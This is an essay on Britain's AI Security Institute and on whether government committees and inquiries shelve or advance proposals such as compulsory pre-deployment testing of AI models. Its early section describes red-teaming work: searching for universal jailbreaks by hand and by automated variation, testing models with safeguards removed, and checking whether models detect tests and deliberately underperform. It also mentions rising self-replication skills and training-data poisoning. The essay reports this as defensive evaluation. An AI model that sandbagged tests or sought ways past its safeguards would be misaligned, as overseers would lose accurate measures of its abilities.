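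A two-year post is shorter than a doctorate and no longer than many project grants. AISI's lasting assets are mostly its software, test questions, records of earlier models and agreements with developers, all of which a new researcher can use on arrival. To keep the staff as well, a government would need to offer permanent posts at close to these salaries.

### From access to report

A pre-deployment test requires the developer's agreement, because no British law obliges a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest public account of how such testing proceeds. It describes how AISI tested the company's protections against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The work covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and continued through both launches.

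OpenAI gave AISI more access than an ordinary customer gets. The testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. They could read the company's internal rules on biological misuse and the step-by-step reasoning of the AI monitors that check for it. OpenAI also switched off some defences during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could examine one layer at a time.

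Testers usually want to know what a model can do if nothing holds it back, so they ask for a version without protections. For instance, AISI researchers let a model attempt a simulated attack on a company's computer network and record how far it gets. The attack has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The researchers also look for signs that the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, since a low score would then be meaningless.

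They also want to know how easily someone could get past the protections on the finished product. AISI's team looked for "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing or disguising requests that defeat the safeguards across a range of harmful questions. The team worked out some by hand and found others with software that tries thousands of variations. In May 2026 AISI's testers told The New York Times that they had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

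When the team finds a weakness, it sends a report to the developer, whose engineers decide how serious the weakness is and whether to fix it. AISI then attacks the new version. In the OpenAI tests, this cycle ran for about three months, with roughly weekly meetings. By the end, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many alarms that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

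Publication comes last and is selective. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It shares much of its other work only with companies and government agencies, and developers don't tell it how they trained their models.

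A university team on a three-year grant could do the technical work in this account, but it would struggle to get access. A company that hands over its unprotected models and internal rules wants the recipient to be a body that can keep secrets and will last. AISI has less control over access than over any other part of the arrangement, and it lost early access to new American models for 17 days in autumn 2026.

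### What AISI has produced

DSIT reports that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of March 2026. The number of weaknesses it has found is less certain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the department's annual report for "dozens of vulnerabilities" found through pre-deployment tests. The institute's director also gave a figure of dozens, but for biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic alone. OpenAI counted more than a dozen detailed reports on its own systems.

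*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) gives a much larger figure, 62,000, from an exercise that AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. This figure probably counts every successful attack, including many that exploited the same flaw, so it should not be added to the others. A raw count is also a weak measure of safety, because a team can report more flaws when the models are worse, when the testers have improved or when more models were tested.

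AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, free software for testing AI models. A researcher supplies a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the model through them and records the results. Its users include several other national institutes and independent testers, some of them in the United States, as well as AI safety non-profits. When two institutes run the same test on the same software, they can compare their results directly. A university group could have written the first version on a grant, but research grants seldom pay for the years of maintenance the software needs afterwards.

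The main publication is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. Its findings include:

- Success on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.
- Experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as they had needed for another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of harmful request.
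- AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

The length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that rate, if AI can complete a one-hour task today, it could complete an eight-hour task in two years.

A trend like this is the best example of knowledge that builds up over time, because measuring it requires testing successive generations of models in a consistent way. The result also depends on the method. In mid-2026 AISI's own researchers showed that giving AI agents more computing time changes how fast progress appears to be, so the eight-month figure may partly reflect the limits that the testers set.

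The AI Security Institute reports on its website that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now perform about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model has about half a year to prepare before the same ability is freely available.

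AISI also publishes scientific research. One study, in *Science*, examined how chatbots change people's political opinions, with more than 76,000 participants. Another, with Anthropic, showed that a tiny amount of corrupted training data can affect a model.

### Whether anyone changed course

Test results, software and papers matter for safety only if a developer or a minister does something differently because of them.

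There is better evidence of AISI's effect on developers. OpenAI says that AISI's reports led it to change its product, correct how it enforced its policies and retrain some of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. It also closed gaps that could have let users enter or extract harmful material without triggering its filters. In March 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "a large number" of weaknesses before release, but the answer gave no figure (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

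OpenAI and the minister both benefit from telling this story, though OpenAI's account is specific enough to be credible. It is still unclear how much difference AISI made. The company's other testing of its biological safeguards ran to more than 5,000 hours, so those testers might have found some of the same flaws. AISI found other flaws only because it had help that a real attacker would lack. Every change OpenAI describes made a planned product safer. OpenAI doesn't mention delaying or cancelling a release because of AISI's findings, which would be much harder for a company to do.

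Other testers have had less success. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he says that companies listen, but they dispute how serious a flaw is, decide for themselves when to fix it and don't promise to act at all. AISI may do better because it is part of a government, but it also depends on the company's agreement.

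There is good evidence that AISI has access to ministers, but little evidence that it influences them. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute runs exercises and briefings for security officials. The UK government said in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that it would use the report to "inform policy decisions", but that is a statement of intent. Beaumont's list of ten achievements for 2025 names no decision that ministers changed.

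Some of AISI's advice is secret, so the public record probably understates its influence. The October 2026 funding may reflect that influence, because much of the money went to defences against cyber attacks and biological threats, two of the dangers that AISI had spent three years measuring. But ministers could have decided to fund those defences because of what they read in the news.

AISI has had a more visible effect on other governments. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped organise the visit, called AISI a template for other countries.

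### Smaller institutes

Few countries could build an institute as large as AISI. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars for its institute, which is less than AISI spends in a year. Most national institutes have a few dozen staff each, so they have to choose between testing models themselves, paying others to test them, and contributing to tests that another country leads.

Adan and colleagues compared these choices by recording what each of the ten members of the international network of institutes did in three joint tests in 2024 and 2025. The countries that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The other members played different parts:

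| Country | Main work in the joint tests | Ran models itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Its own tests in both 2025 exercises | Yes |
| Japan | Took part as a member of the network | Yes, in at least one exercise |
| Canada | Translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi; helped with cybersecurity analysis | No record of it |
| Kenya | Annotated and analysed Kiswahili; wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation | No record of it |

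A small institute can add tests for risks that matter locally. Kenya was one of only two members outside the lead countries to contribute new tasks to the 2025 test of AI agents, and its tasks covered risks that matter to Kenyans. But the lead institutes ran the tasks and scored them with their own tools. Automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice its mistakes had little control over it.

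The researchers say Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public evidence that it has its own computing resources. Schwab and colleagues found no body for evaluating AI in Kenya in their mapping, described earlier. Both findings can be right if the institute is mainly a team that joins other countries' tests.

Canada is much richer and played a similar part, so money isn't the whole explanation. Its institute may have preferred to concentrate on languages and on funding research elsewhere. Australia, by contrast, ran its own tests in 2025, before its dedicated centre opened in 2026, which suggests that researchers elsewhere in government can do some of an institute's work. For a small country, employing a few people who can run models seems to matter more than having a dedicated institute.

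### A second institute, for biology

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that the lab will be an independent non-profit organised like AISI. Its first tasks are to spot new biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory will take part, and the medicines regulator will work with the lab on how to regulate AI-designed drugs. At the announcement the government did not name a director, site or starting date, or say how many years the £100 million has to cover.

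The lab was part of a wider package. The amounts in Reuters' list add up to £621 million, and by Budget day, four days later, the total had grown to more than £700 million, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. Much of it has little to do with AI safety research:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including the lab | £165 million |
| Cyber defence | £130 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
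| Investment in British companies working on robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing | £60 million |
| AI research and government purchasing | £60 million |
| Regional projects, economic research, chip design and a prize | £86 million |

AISI's share is about a fifth of the £621 million. The lab only partly counts as safety research, because it will mostly use AI to detect and treat disease, while AISI tests whether AI systems could help someone cause an outbreak. The two kinds of work support each other, since better detection limits the damage if a model's safeguards fail, but a government that funded only the lab would learn little about the models.

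The lab will also be closer to the AI companies than AISI is. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. None of this is cash, and the companies set the prices of their own models, so the help may cost them far less than £200 million. The lab could still find the help hard to replace. If it builds its methods around two companies' models and the credits then run out, it will face the same problem as the African projects, with a larger staff to pay.

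## The case that committees are used to shelve proposals

Critics think governments like committees because they are quick to announce and let ministers look busy without deciding anything. Elledge (2025) wrote in *The public inquiry industrial complex*, a New Statesman article, "No one ever lost an election by announcing an enquiry." Elledge's example was social care. A commission under Andrew Dilnot had studied how to pay for it in 2010–11, and in January 2025 the government announced another, due to report in 2028. Elledge guessed that ministers wanted national consensus and political cover, and doubted that they would get either so close to an election.

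### Where the long grass claim comes from

The complaint dates back to at least 1855, when William Gladstone, a future prime minister, grumbled that parliamentary committees were good at "overloading every question with ten or fifteen times the quantity of matter" it needed. *Government by Inquiry* (2005), a report by the MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee, quotes him and adds a modern version, that ministers were "more cynically alleged" to use inquiries to kick an issue into the long grass, blame their predecessors, make a gesture or give in to public pressure. It does not say who made the allegation.

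Two of their witnesses came close to saying that governments use inquiries to shelve problems. Sir Ian Kennedy, who had chaired the inquiry into deaths at Bristol Royal Infirmary, said that ministers sometimes had "a somewhat perverse motive" for setting one up. Lord Heseltine, a former deputy prime minister, said that "No Government wants inquiries", because they usually come when the government is in trouble. Heseltine's remark is often cited alongside the claim about shelving but fits it badly, because a government in trouble would welcome an inquiry if it reliably buried the scandal. The Public Administration Select Committee's *Ninth Report* of 2008 also noted that governments have an interest in not setting up inquiries that might embarrass them.

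Academics were already making this claim in the 1990s. *Scything the grass* (2007), by the political scientist Sulitzeanu-Kenan, cites Diana Woodhouse, who wrote in 1995 that an inquiry takes an issue out of the political arena and deflects controversy. Woodhouse later advised the MPs on their 2005 report, so the two sources are not entirely independent. In 1999 Mark Bovens and colleagues described how policymakers could silence critics by telling them "we are looking into these matters". Sulitzeanu-Kenan knew of no earlier test of the claim, and the 2007 study found that press coverage faded at much the same rate with or without an inquiry.

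People also use the phrase loosely. In 2015 the House of Lords debated the government's reply to a committee that had reviewed the Inquiries Act. Ministers had rejected one of the committee's central recommendations, that they should normally use the Act when they set up an inquiry. Lord Soley called their reasons "an attempt to find a field with very long grass", according to Parallel Parliament's *Inquiries Act 2005 (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2015). But the ministers had given an answer, and the critics' more serious charge is that committees let ministers avoid saying no.

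### How a committee could stop a bill

The bill described earlier would make developers submit large AI models for outside testing before release. Suppose the minister does not want to pass it, because AI companies object, or vote it down, because the public supports it, so she appoints a committee.

Once the government announces a committee, the bill's supporters can no longer complain that the government is ignoring the problem. Lord Howe, a former minister with experience of several inquiries, listed showing that "something is being done" among the purposes of inquiries.

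The minister can then tell them to wait. Whenever an MP asks about testing, she replies that it would be wrong to prejudge the committee's work. Some of the bill's best advocates may join the committee, and others will spend months writing evidence for it instead of lobbying. A public inquiry can also delay parliamentary investigations, because rules and conventions discourage parliamentary committees from examining the same events at the same time.

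Committees can take long enough for the people in charge to change. British public inquiries take two and a half years on average, and the longest took more than thirteen (Flinders, 2024, *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*). Policy reviews are quicker, and 38 of the 66 that Paxton and Rutter examined finished within a year, but a minister can still leave before a review is finished. Michael Gove commissioned the National Food Strategy as environment secretary in 2018. By the time Henry Dimbleby delivered it in 2021, George Eustice held the job, and he largely rejected it. An election can also replace the whole government during a review.

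Nobody has to follow the report when it arrives. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, told Elledge that survivors and victims do most of the work of getting an inquiry's recommendations carried out, by putting pressure on politicians through the press. A bill meant to prevent an AI disaster has no survivors to campaign for it. Its supporters would be researchers and charities, who interest newspapers less.

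The minister now has to choose between refusing the committee's proposals and saying very little. A refusal gives opponents a date, a headline and a set of reasons to attack. If she welcomes the report and promises a full response in due course, journalists have hardly anything to write about. A review's terms of reference only occasionally oblige the government to reply. Governments can shelve a proposal this way even after it has become law. Parliament legislated for Dilnot's cap on lifetime care costs, but the review had not said where the money would come from, and successive governments put off introducing the cap.

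Delay would be particularly harmful in AI policy. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months. If that rate continues, the length will nearly triple during a one-year review and grow about thirteenfold during an inquiry of average length. By then the committee's evidence would be about obsolete models, which would give a reluctant minister a defensible reason to ask for another review.

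### What the minister controls

Flinders notes that ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry, what it may examine, what resources it has and who chairs it, and then decide what to do with its report. The Spectator Australia's *Why Sunak fears the Covid inquiry* (2023) reports a former Labour spin doctor's advice on using these powers. The first rule was not to hold an inquiry. A government "stupid enough" to hold one should make sure it is not independent, give it no powers, know the conclusion it wants, write the remit to match and choose a chair who understands what is expected.

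The terms of reference matter most when a rival proposal has already been made, since the minister can write them to exclude it. But a determined chair can sometimes get them changed. After gathering its evidence, the Pensions Commission of the mid-2000s told ministers that they had asked about the wrong problem and got permission to study a broader one.

Ministers can influence a committee's answer more subtly by choosing its members. In 2002 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, wanted a review to support higher health spending paid for by a rise in National Insurance, a tax on earnings. He picked the banker Derek Wanless over Adair Turner, who wanted to ask more fundamental questions about the health service. Brown intended to carry out the policy, so a minister's control over a review is weak evidence that they mean to shelve the proposal. A minister who wanted an AI committee to achieve nothing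 might appoint people certain to disagree with each other.

Weakening a review through its staff and pay attracts less notice. Paxton and Rutter warn that a department can fill the review team with poor performers, or with officials too junior to get answers from other departments. Sir Howard Davies, who chaired the Airports Commission, told them that the department's refusal to pay the commissioners made him reluctant to ask for much of their time. An AI committee would be especially vulnerable to these tactics, because the experts it needs can earn far more elsewhere and it would rely on officials to check what companies told it.

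The minister also controls much of the timing. She sets the deadline at the start, and the government usually publishes a policy review's report, so it can choose a busy news day. An inquiry held outside the Inquiries Act has no specific duty to publish its report. The government's formal response can take several more months, during which officials can say they are considering the recommendations.

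### Avoiding blame

The academic theory behind the critics' case starts from the observation that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver concluded that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. A committee can help them by delaying blame or shifting it to someone else.

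Suppose, for illustration, that a minister would lose 10 points of popularity now by refusing an inquiry. If she appointed one, she would lose only 2 points now, but there is a 50 percent chance of a critical report later, which would lose her another 20. Her expected loss from appointing it is 2 + 10 = 12 points, so she refuses if she gives later losses the same weight as immediate ones. But if she thinks there is an even chance that she will have left the job before the report appears, the expected later loss falls to 5 points and the total to 7, so she appoints the inquiry.

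Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) tested the theory on British decisions between 1984 and 2003. It used national newspapers to identify public crises and recorded whether ministers had appointed an independent inquiry into each. They had done so in 6.6 percent of cases, which implies about 44 inquiries, since 620 issues had none. The analysis compared the inquiry cases with a random sample of the rest, a common method for studying rare events. The factors included press coverage, measured by counting articles, and how close the blame came to the government, as judged by coders. The coders treated blame as remote when it fell on private individuals, companies or local authorities. The model also allowed for the government's popularity, the timing of elections, who was prime minister and whether ministers had already refused an inquiry.

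Short-term blame avoidance, press coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced whether ministers opened an inquiry into a crisis. This is good evidence that ministers consider their own survival when making that decision. It is weaker evidence that they use inquiries to shelve issues, because they opened no inquiry into about fourteen out of fifteen issues, many of which probably faded on their own. The study also excluded commissions that advise on policy, the type most likely to consider an AI bill.

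Even if ministers appoint inquiries to escape blame, the tactic may not work. In *If they get it right* (2006), Sulitzeanu-Kenan ran two online experiments with 474 British citizens to test whether appointing an inquiry, and the report that followed, changed whom people held responsible in ways that helped the minister. The results did not support that idea. A later review, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), concludes that people see an inquiry as legitimate during its investigation because it is independent, but judge it by its findings once it reports. A minister may therefore benefit from that legitimacy only until the report is published.

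Evidence from Chile is closer to the AI case because it concerns commissions of experts. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026) covers 1990 to 2022 and uses a very large database of news reports to measure the frequency and severity of critical events. Governments appointed more commissions when the president was unpopular and critical events were frequent, but fewer when events were severe or prolonged. The study's explanation is that handing authority to experts can be riskier than keeping it. If the same pattern holds for AI, governments would be more likely to appoint a commission during a run of small embarrassments, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice, than after a disaster.

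A minister considering a testing bill before any disaster has no past failure to explain. She fears blame for what she does next, either from companies that lose business or from the public if an untested model causes harm.

### Other reasons to appoint a review

Paxton and Rutter list eight reasons why British governments commission independent reviews. Only the last is delay.

| Reason | British example |
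|---|---|
| Prepare the ground for a policy that ministers already want | Wanless review of health spending, 2002 |
| Build agreement before a hard choice | Social care commission, announced in 2025 |
| Understand a problem | Carol Black's review of the drugs market, 2020 |
| Find ideas for a problem with no agreed solution | Matthew Taylor's review of the labour market, 2017 |
| Check how a policy is going | Review of HS2, a high-speed railway, 2020 |
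| Find savings | Philip Green's review of government spending, 2010 |
| Gain influence abroad | Stern review of climate change, commissioned in 2005 |
| Look busy while putting off a decision | Browne review of tuition fees and Airports Commission |

A review can belong in several rows. Elledge treats the social care commission as a way to avoid a choice, while the government said it wanted a national consensus, and both could be true. The subjects of reviews are also hard. Lord Burns, who led several, said that in most of them the arguments were "finely balanced, sort of 55–45". Compulsory testing of AI models is similarly balanced for many ministers, since officials would have to decide which models to cover, who should test them and what to do if a model fails.

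Ministers may not know what they want from an inquiry. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) found that neither the government nor the public has a clear, shared idea of what public inquiries are for. A minister under pressure may have announced one without much of a plan, so it may be a mistake to look for a hidden motive.

### Two reviews that reported after an election

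The Labour government commissioned Lord Browne's review of university tuition fees in 2009, with a report due shortly after the 2010 general election. Paxton and Rutter describe an explicit agreement between the business secretary and his Conservative shadow to keep a fee rise out of the campaign, so that whoever won would be free to decide. The review recommended removing the cap on fees, but the new coalition government raised it instead.

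Browne's proposals did not lapse, although ministers softened them. But voters were harmed, because they chose a parliament without hearing what either main party planned to do about fees. If the government and the opposition both feared a row over compulsory AI testing, they could likewise agree to refer it to a review and decline to discuss it until after polling day.

The Airports Commission is a better example for the critics. David Cameron's government set it up in 2012, when he did not want to take a position on expanding Heathrow, and it was due to report shortly after the 2015 election. After extensive analysis and public consultation, it recommended a third runway. Davies told Paxton and Rutter that the prime minister reacted as if there had been an outbreak of salmonella in the kitchens at Eton, his old school. Construction had not begun ten years later, though the government announced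 its support for expansion in early 2025.

The commission took about three of those years. The rest came after it had given a clear answer, and Paxton and Rutter put much of that delay down to a lack of backing from successive prime ministers, including Boris Johnson, whose constituency was a few miles from the site. Those prime ministers would presumably have been just as reluctant without a commission. Paxton and Rutter also suspect that, while Cameron was using the commission to avoid a decision, senior civil servants wanted it to force him to face one.

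### Why a motive to delay is not enough

The Pensions Commission shows that a minister who agrees to a committee to delay a proposal may fail to shelve it. Brown agreed to the commission only on condition that its final report came after the 2005 election, when he might be in a position to bury the findings. The commission still led to major reform while he was prime minister, because he could not control how persuasive it would be.

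A minister who dislikes a testing bill can also stop it in other ways, such as refusing it time for debate. If she would have done that anyway, the bill would have failed without the committee. The committee may even have helped the bill's supporters by putting a detailed version of their proposal on the public record for a later government to use. A committee does the most damage when a bill has enough votes to pass and some of its supporters agree to wait.

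No one knows how often reviews fail. Paxton and Rutter say that many reports have been shelved, but they could not work out what share because the government keeps no systematic record of its reviews. They built their sample of 66 by searching for parliamentary debates with words such as "review" or "commission" in the title, and they warn that it is probably unrepresentative. A review that ministers quietly ignored might never have had such a debate. Successful reviews can also be easy to overlook, because their proposals become ordinary law. Millions of British workers pay into a workplace pension without having heard of the commission that proposed enrolling them automatically, while Heathrow's unbuilt runway has been in the news for years.

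Academic research has a similar weakness. Critch (2023), in *Britain's 'favoured response' to crises*, reviewed the literature on public inquiries and found that the critical view, that inquiries serve the state's interests, is the more popular one. But most of the research examines one inquiry at a time, often from secondary sources. Scholars tend to pick famous scandals, where suspicion of the government is already high, so their conclusions may not apply to a low-profile technical review of AI testing. Critch still thinks the critics are right to reject the idea that governments hold inquiries purely for the public good.

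### The opposite complaint

Some opponents of AI regulation fear that a committee will achieve too much. Myers (2024) attacked a plan for an AI task force in Washington state in *Senate Bill 5838, to create a government task force*, written for the Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank. Under the bill, the task force would recommend rules on testing AI systems before public release, and measures for auditing and oversight. Myers expected these rules to slow useful products, such as software that helps households save energy.

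Much of Myers's criticism was about who would write the rules. The task force would have at least 42 members, and Myers counted only 11 from groups with some expertise in AI. Most of the others would be politicians or representatives of interest groups, each with its own agenda. Myers also thought that a body meeting infrequently would always be behind the companies and researchers who follow AI every day. Myers argued that legislators should instead deal with particular harms, such as loss of privacy, whatever technology causes them.

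Myers gave no example of a task force that had led to excessive regulation, so the argument is a prediction. The hearing on the bill offers some support for it, because many witnesses asked for their own organisations to have a seat. They seem to have expected the task force to matter, though an organisation might want a seat just in case, since holding one takes little effort. The size of the group could also have the opposite effect from the one Myers feared, because 42 people with different agendas may struggle to agree on any rule strict enough to slow a company down.

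Myers and the critics who say committees shelve proposals can both be right about different committees. A task force gives a legislature a reason to wait when a testing law is close to passing, but it may produce the first draft of such a law when none has been written. Myers thought the Washington sponsors wanted to oversee AI but were unsure what to oversee or how. If so, there was little for the task force to delay.

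## The case that committees can lead to action

Defenders argue that committees can make reform more likely. The Congressional Research Service notes that a committee's members can study a complicated subject for longer than legislators can. They can also bargain in private over terms that rival parties would accept. On the testing bill, for instance, AI companies might agree to outside tests if the law protected their trade secrets, and safety campaigners might agree to exempt smaller models if the testers were independent. If ministers still refuse to act, the committee's plan is ready in case an accident changes their minds.

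### How Tama measured influence

The best evidence for this view comes from American commissions on national security. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), Jordan Tama tested the assumption, held by most commentators, that such commissions achieve little. Barack Obama called forming a commission "the oldest Washington stunt in the book" during the 2008 presidential campaign.

Tama, a political scientist, defined a commission as a temporary panel that Congress or the executive branch had set up only to give advice. It had to have at least two members, including at least one private citizen, and had to report within four years. This excluded the base-closure commissions described earlier, because their power was more than advisory. The book covers all 51 national security commissions that reported between the start of the Reagan administration in 1981 and the end of 2006. His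 later *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013) extends the data to January 2009.

He measured influence in two ways. For each commission, he checked whether the government had adopted the recommendations its report stressed most fully, partly or not at all within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. The median was 2.95.

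In *What Makes Commissions Successful*, a memo to a new US commission on AI, Tama and Kirchhoff (2019) gave the adoption rates for the 55 commissions in the extended data. They separated crisis commissions, which follow a disaster or government scandal, from agenda commissions, which politicians set up in calmer times to advance a policy goal.

| Main recommendations | Crisis commissions | Agenda commissions |
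|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 56% | 31% |
| Partly adopted | 15% | 17% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 52% |

On these figures, the critics are roughly right about agenda commissions and wrong about crisis commissions, as Tama also concludes. According to the memo to the AI commission, "a betting political scientist" would expect about half of the commission's recommendations to lead to some government action.

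The percentages refer to recommendations, so they do not show how many commissions achieved anything. According to Tama, a 1975 study of 99 American commissions by Thomas Wolanin found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from about half of them.

### Crisis, executive branch, narrow task

Tama expected a commission to have more influence if it was formed in a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress set it up, and if it had a narrow task. A disaster or scandal makes existing policy unpopular, so politicians need a proposal to unite behind. The executive branch can appoint members faster, and its commissions tend to be less polarised, so they are more likely to report while politicians still feel pressure to act. A narrow task makes it easier for members to agree and then to campaign for what they propose. Statistical tests on the 51 commissions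 supported all three expectations after allowing for other differences between the commissions.

Tama also concluded that most commissions get their influence more from political credibility than from expertise. That credibility comes from the independence and standing of their members and the mix of parties. More than two-thirds of the panels he studied reported unanimously. A government that wanted results from an AI committee might therefore do better to appoint people whom both parties trust, with technical staff to advise them, than to fill the seats with machine-learning researchers.

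That credibility may matter more to politicians than to voters. *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (2017) used four survey experiments to compare how Americans responded to a president who appointed a commission and to one who acted alone. Approval was about the same, and people did not expect the commission's policies to work any better.

The three conditions are only tendencies. The 9/11 Commission got the highest rating even though Congress created it and gave it a broad task. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to recommend how the United States should defend itself against cyber attacks, met none of the conditions. FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025) reports that within two years the government had carried out 58 percent of its 82 recommendations, at least in part. FDD, a Washington think tank, houses the project that continues the commission's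 work, so it has an interest in this result. Its memo compares the 58 percent with Tama's 31 percent for agenda commissions, but Tama's figure counts only full adoption. The average that includes partial adoption is 48 percent. The Solarium record is still good, because it covers every recommendation and requires some action, whereas Tama looked only at whether the government had adopted the main proposals.

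The commission's staff attributed much of this to how they wrote the report. They turned 54 of the recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, so members of Congress could copy the text straight into the annual defence bill. Nine months after the report came out, 22 of the provisions were in that bill.

### What the reviewers objected to

Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, praised Tama's book but questioned how he measured success. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, noted that Tama had interviewed a median of six people per commission, and only two for some. A commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown commission on the intelligence agencies scored only 2.78, despite what Johnson considered quiet but important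 improvements. Johnson had worked for that commission's chairman and was hardly neutral, but the Bremer score is hard to explain if the ratings measure changes in policy. Tama replied that officials who rated commissions would have considered effects that outsiders could not see.

Glenn Hastedt objected that Tama counted a reform as a success once the government had adopted it, even if nobody carried it out properly. This objection matters more for AI. The 9/11 Commission, for example, led to a board to protect privacy and civil liberties, which Hastedt described as virtually invisible under two presidents. Tama answered that commissions have usually disbanded before officials carry out a reform, so they cannot control how it is done. That is fair to the commissioners, but people who want AI models tested need the tests to take place. Amy Zegart judged intelligence commissions of the 1990s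 by whether their reforms were carried out, and found that they had achieved very little. Tama attributes part of the difference between their findings to the lack of a major crisis in the period she studied.

Hastedt also thought Tama gave too much credit to the Iraq Study Group, whose main proposals President George W. Bush rejected in 2006. In reply, Tama cited interviews with senior officials from the campaign of Obama, who had mocked commissions as a candidate. The officials told Tama that they had deliberately based Obama's plan for leaving Iraq, one of his main policies, on the group's report.

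### A plan that waited for a disaster

In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Warren Rudman, warned that an attack on Americans on their own soil was likely within 25 years. It proposed a new agency for homeland security. According to Holsti and colleagues, the New York Times ran no articles about the warnings at the time, and Bush and his vice-president declined a briefing.

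The attacks of September 11 came eight months later. According to Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), Senator Joseph Lieberman then called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. In November 2002 the bill led to the Department of Homeland Security, which combined some 22 organisations with 180,000 employees. One congressional aide told Tama, "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist."

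Critics can also cite this case, because the government acted on the plan only after the kind of attack it was meant to prevent. The law came 22 months after the report, just inside the two-year limit used in Tama's figures. If the attacks had happened three months later and Congress had taken equally long to respond, the commission's main proposal would have counted as a failure.

An AI testing law that listed particular abilities or set a size limit for models could be out of date within two years, whereas a proposal to merge government agencies still made sense after that long. A committee could reduce this problem by writing the duty to test into its draft bill and leaving a regulator to update the technical details.

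### The 9/11 Commission

After the September 11 attacks, the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress held a joint inquiry. It uncovered serious failings, but the members split along party lines over who was to blame and could not agree on remedies, as Tama wrote in 2021 for Good Authority, a political science website. The 9/11 Commission that followed had five Democrats and five Republicans, all private citizens who had previously held public office. They issued a unanimous report after about 18 months.

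Tama attributes that agreement partly to the time the commissioners spent together. Slade Gorton, a former Republican senator, recalled that he and others had decided not to write minority opinions, out of respect for their colleagues and because dissent would have weakened the report. Commissioners also have less to gain from disagreeing publicly than elected politicians do, since it wins them no votes.

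The report came out in July 2004 and became a bestseller. It called for a national counterterrorism centre and a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies. The idea of such a director dated back to at least 1971. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed the changes at first, but the public supported them, and Congress passed a law that year, though it gave the director less control over budgets and staff than the commission wanted. Former commissioners kept campaigning after the commission closed, and published "report cards" on the government's progress.

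The attacks alone had not produced this reform in nearly three years, and neither had an inquiry by sitting politicians. The comparison is imperfect because the commission could build on the joint inquiry's findings, but it suggests that the form of a committee matters even when the crisis is the same.

### The Pensions Commission

Politicians can lose control of a commission they appoint. Rhett Dawson, who directed the staff of two American commissions, told Tama that "it's like watching a hog learning to ice-skate". The UK Pensions Commission is an example. Gordon Brown, as chancellor, agreed to it only if its final report came after the 2005 election, and no sudden disaster helped it.

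The Institute for Government's *Pensions Commission policy reunion* (2010) records participants' recollections of the commission. Brown's Treasury also insisted on excluding the state pension from the remit, but the commissioners could examine its effect on private saving, and they used this to bring it back into the discussion. The commission had only three members: Adair Turner, a former leader of the main employers' organisation; Jeannie Drake, a trade unionist; and John Hills, an academic.

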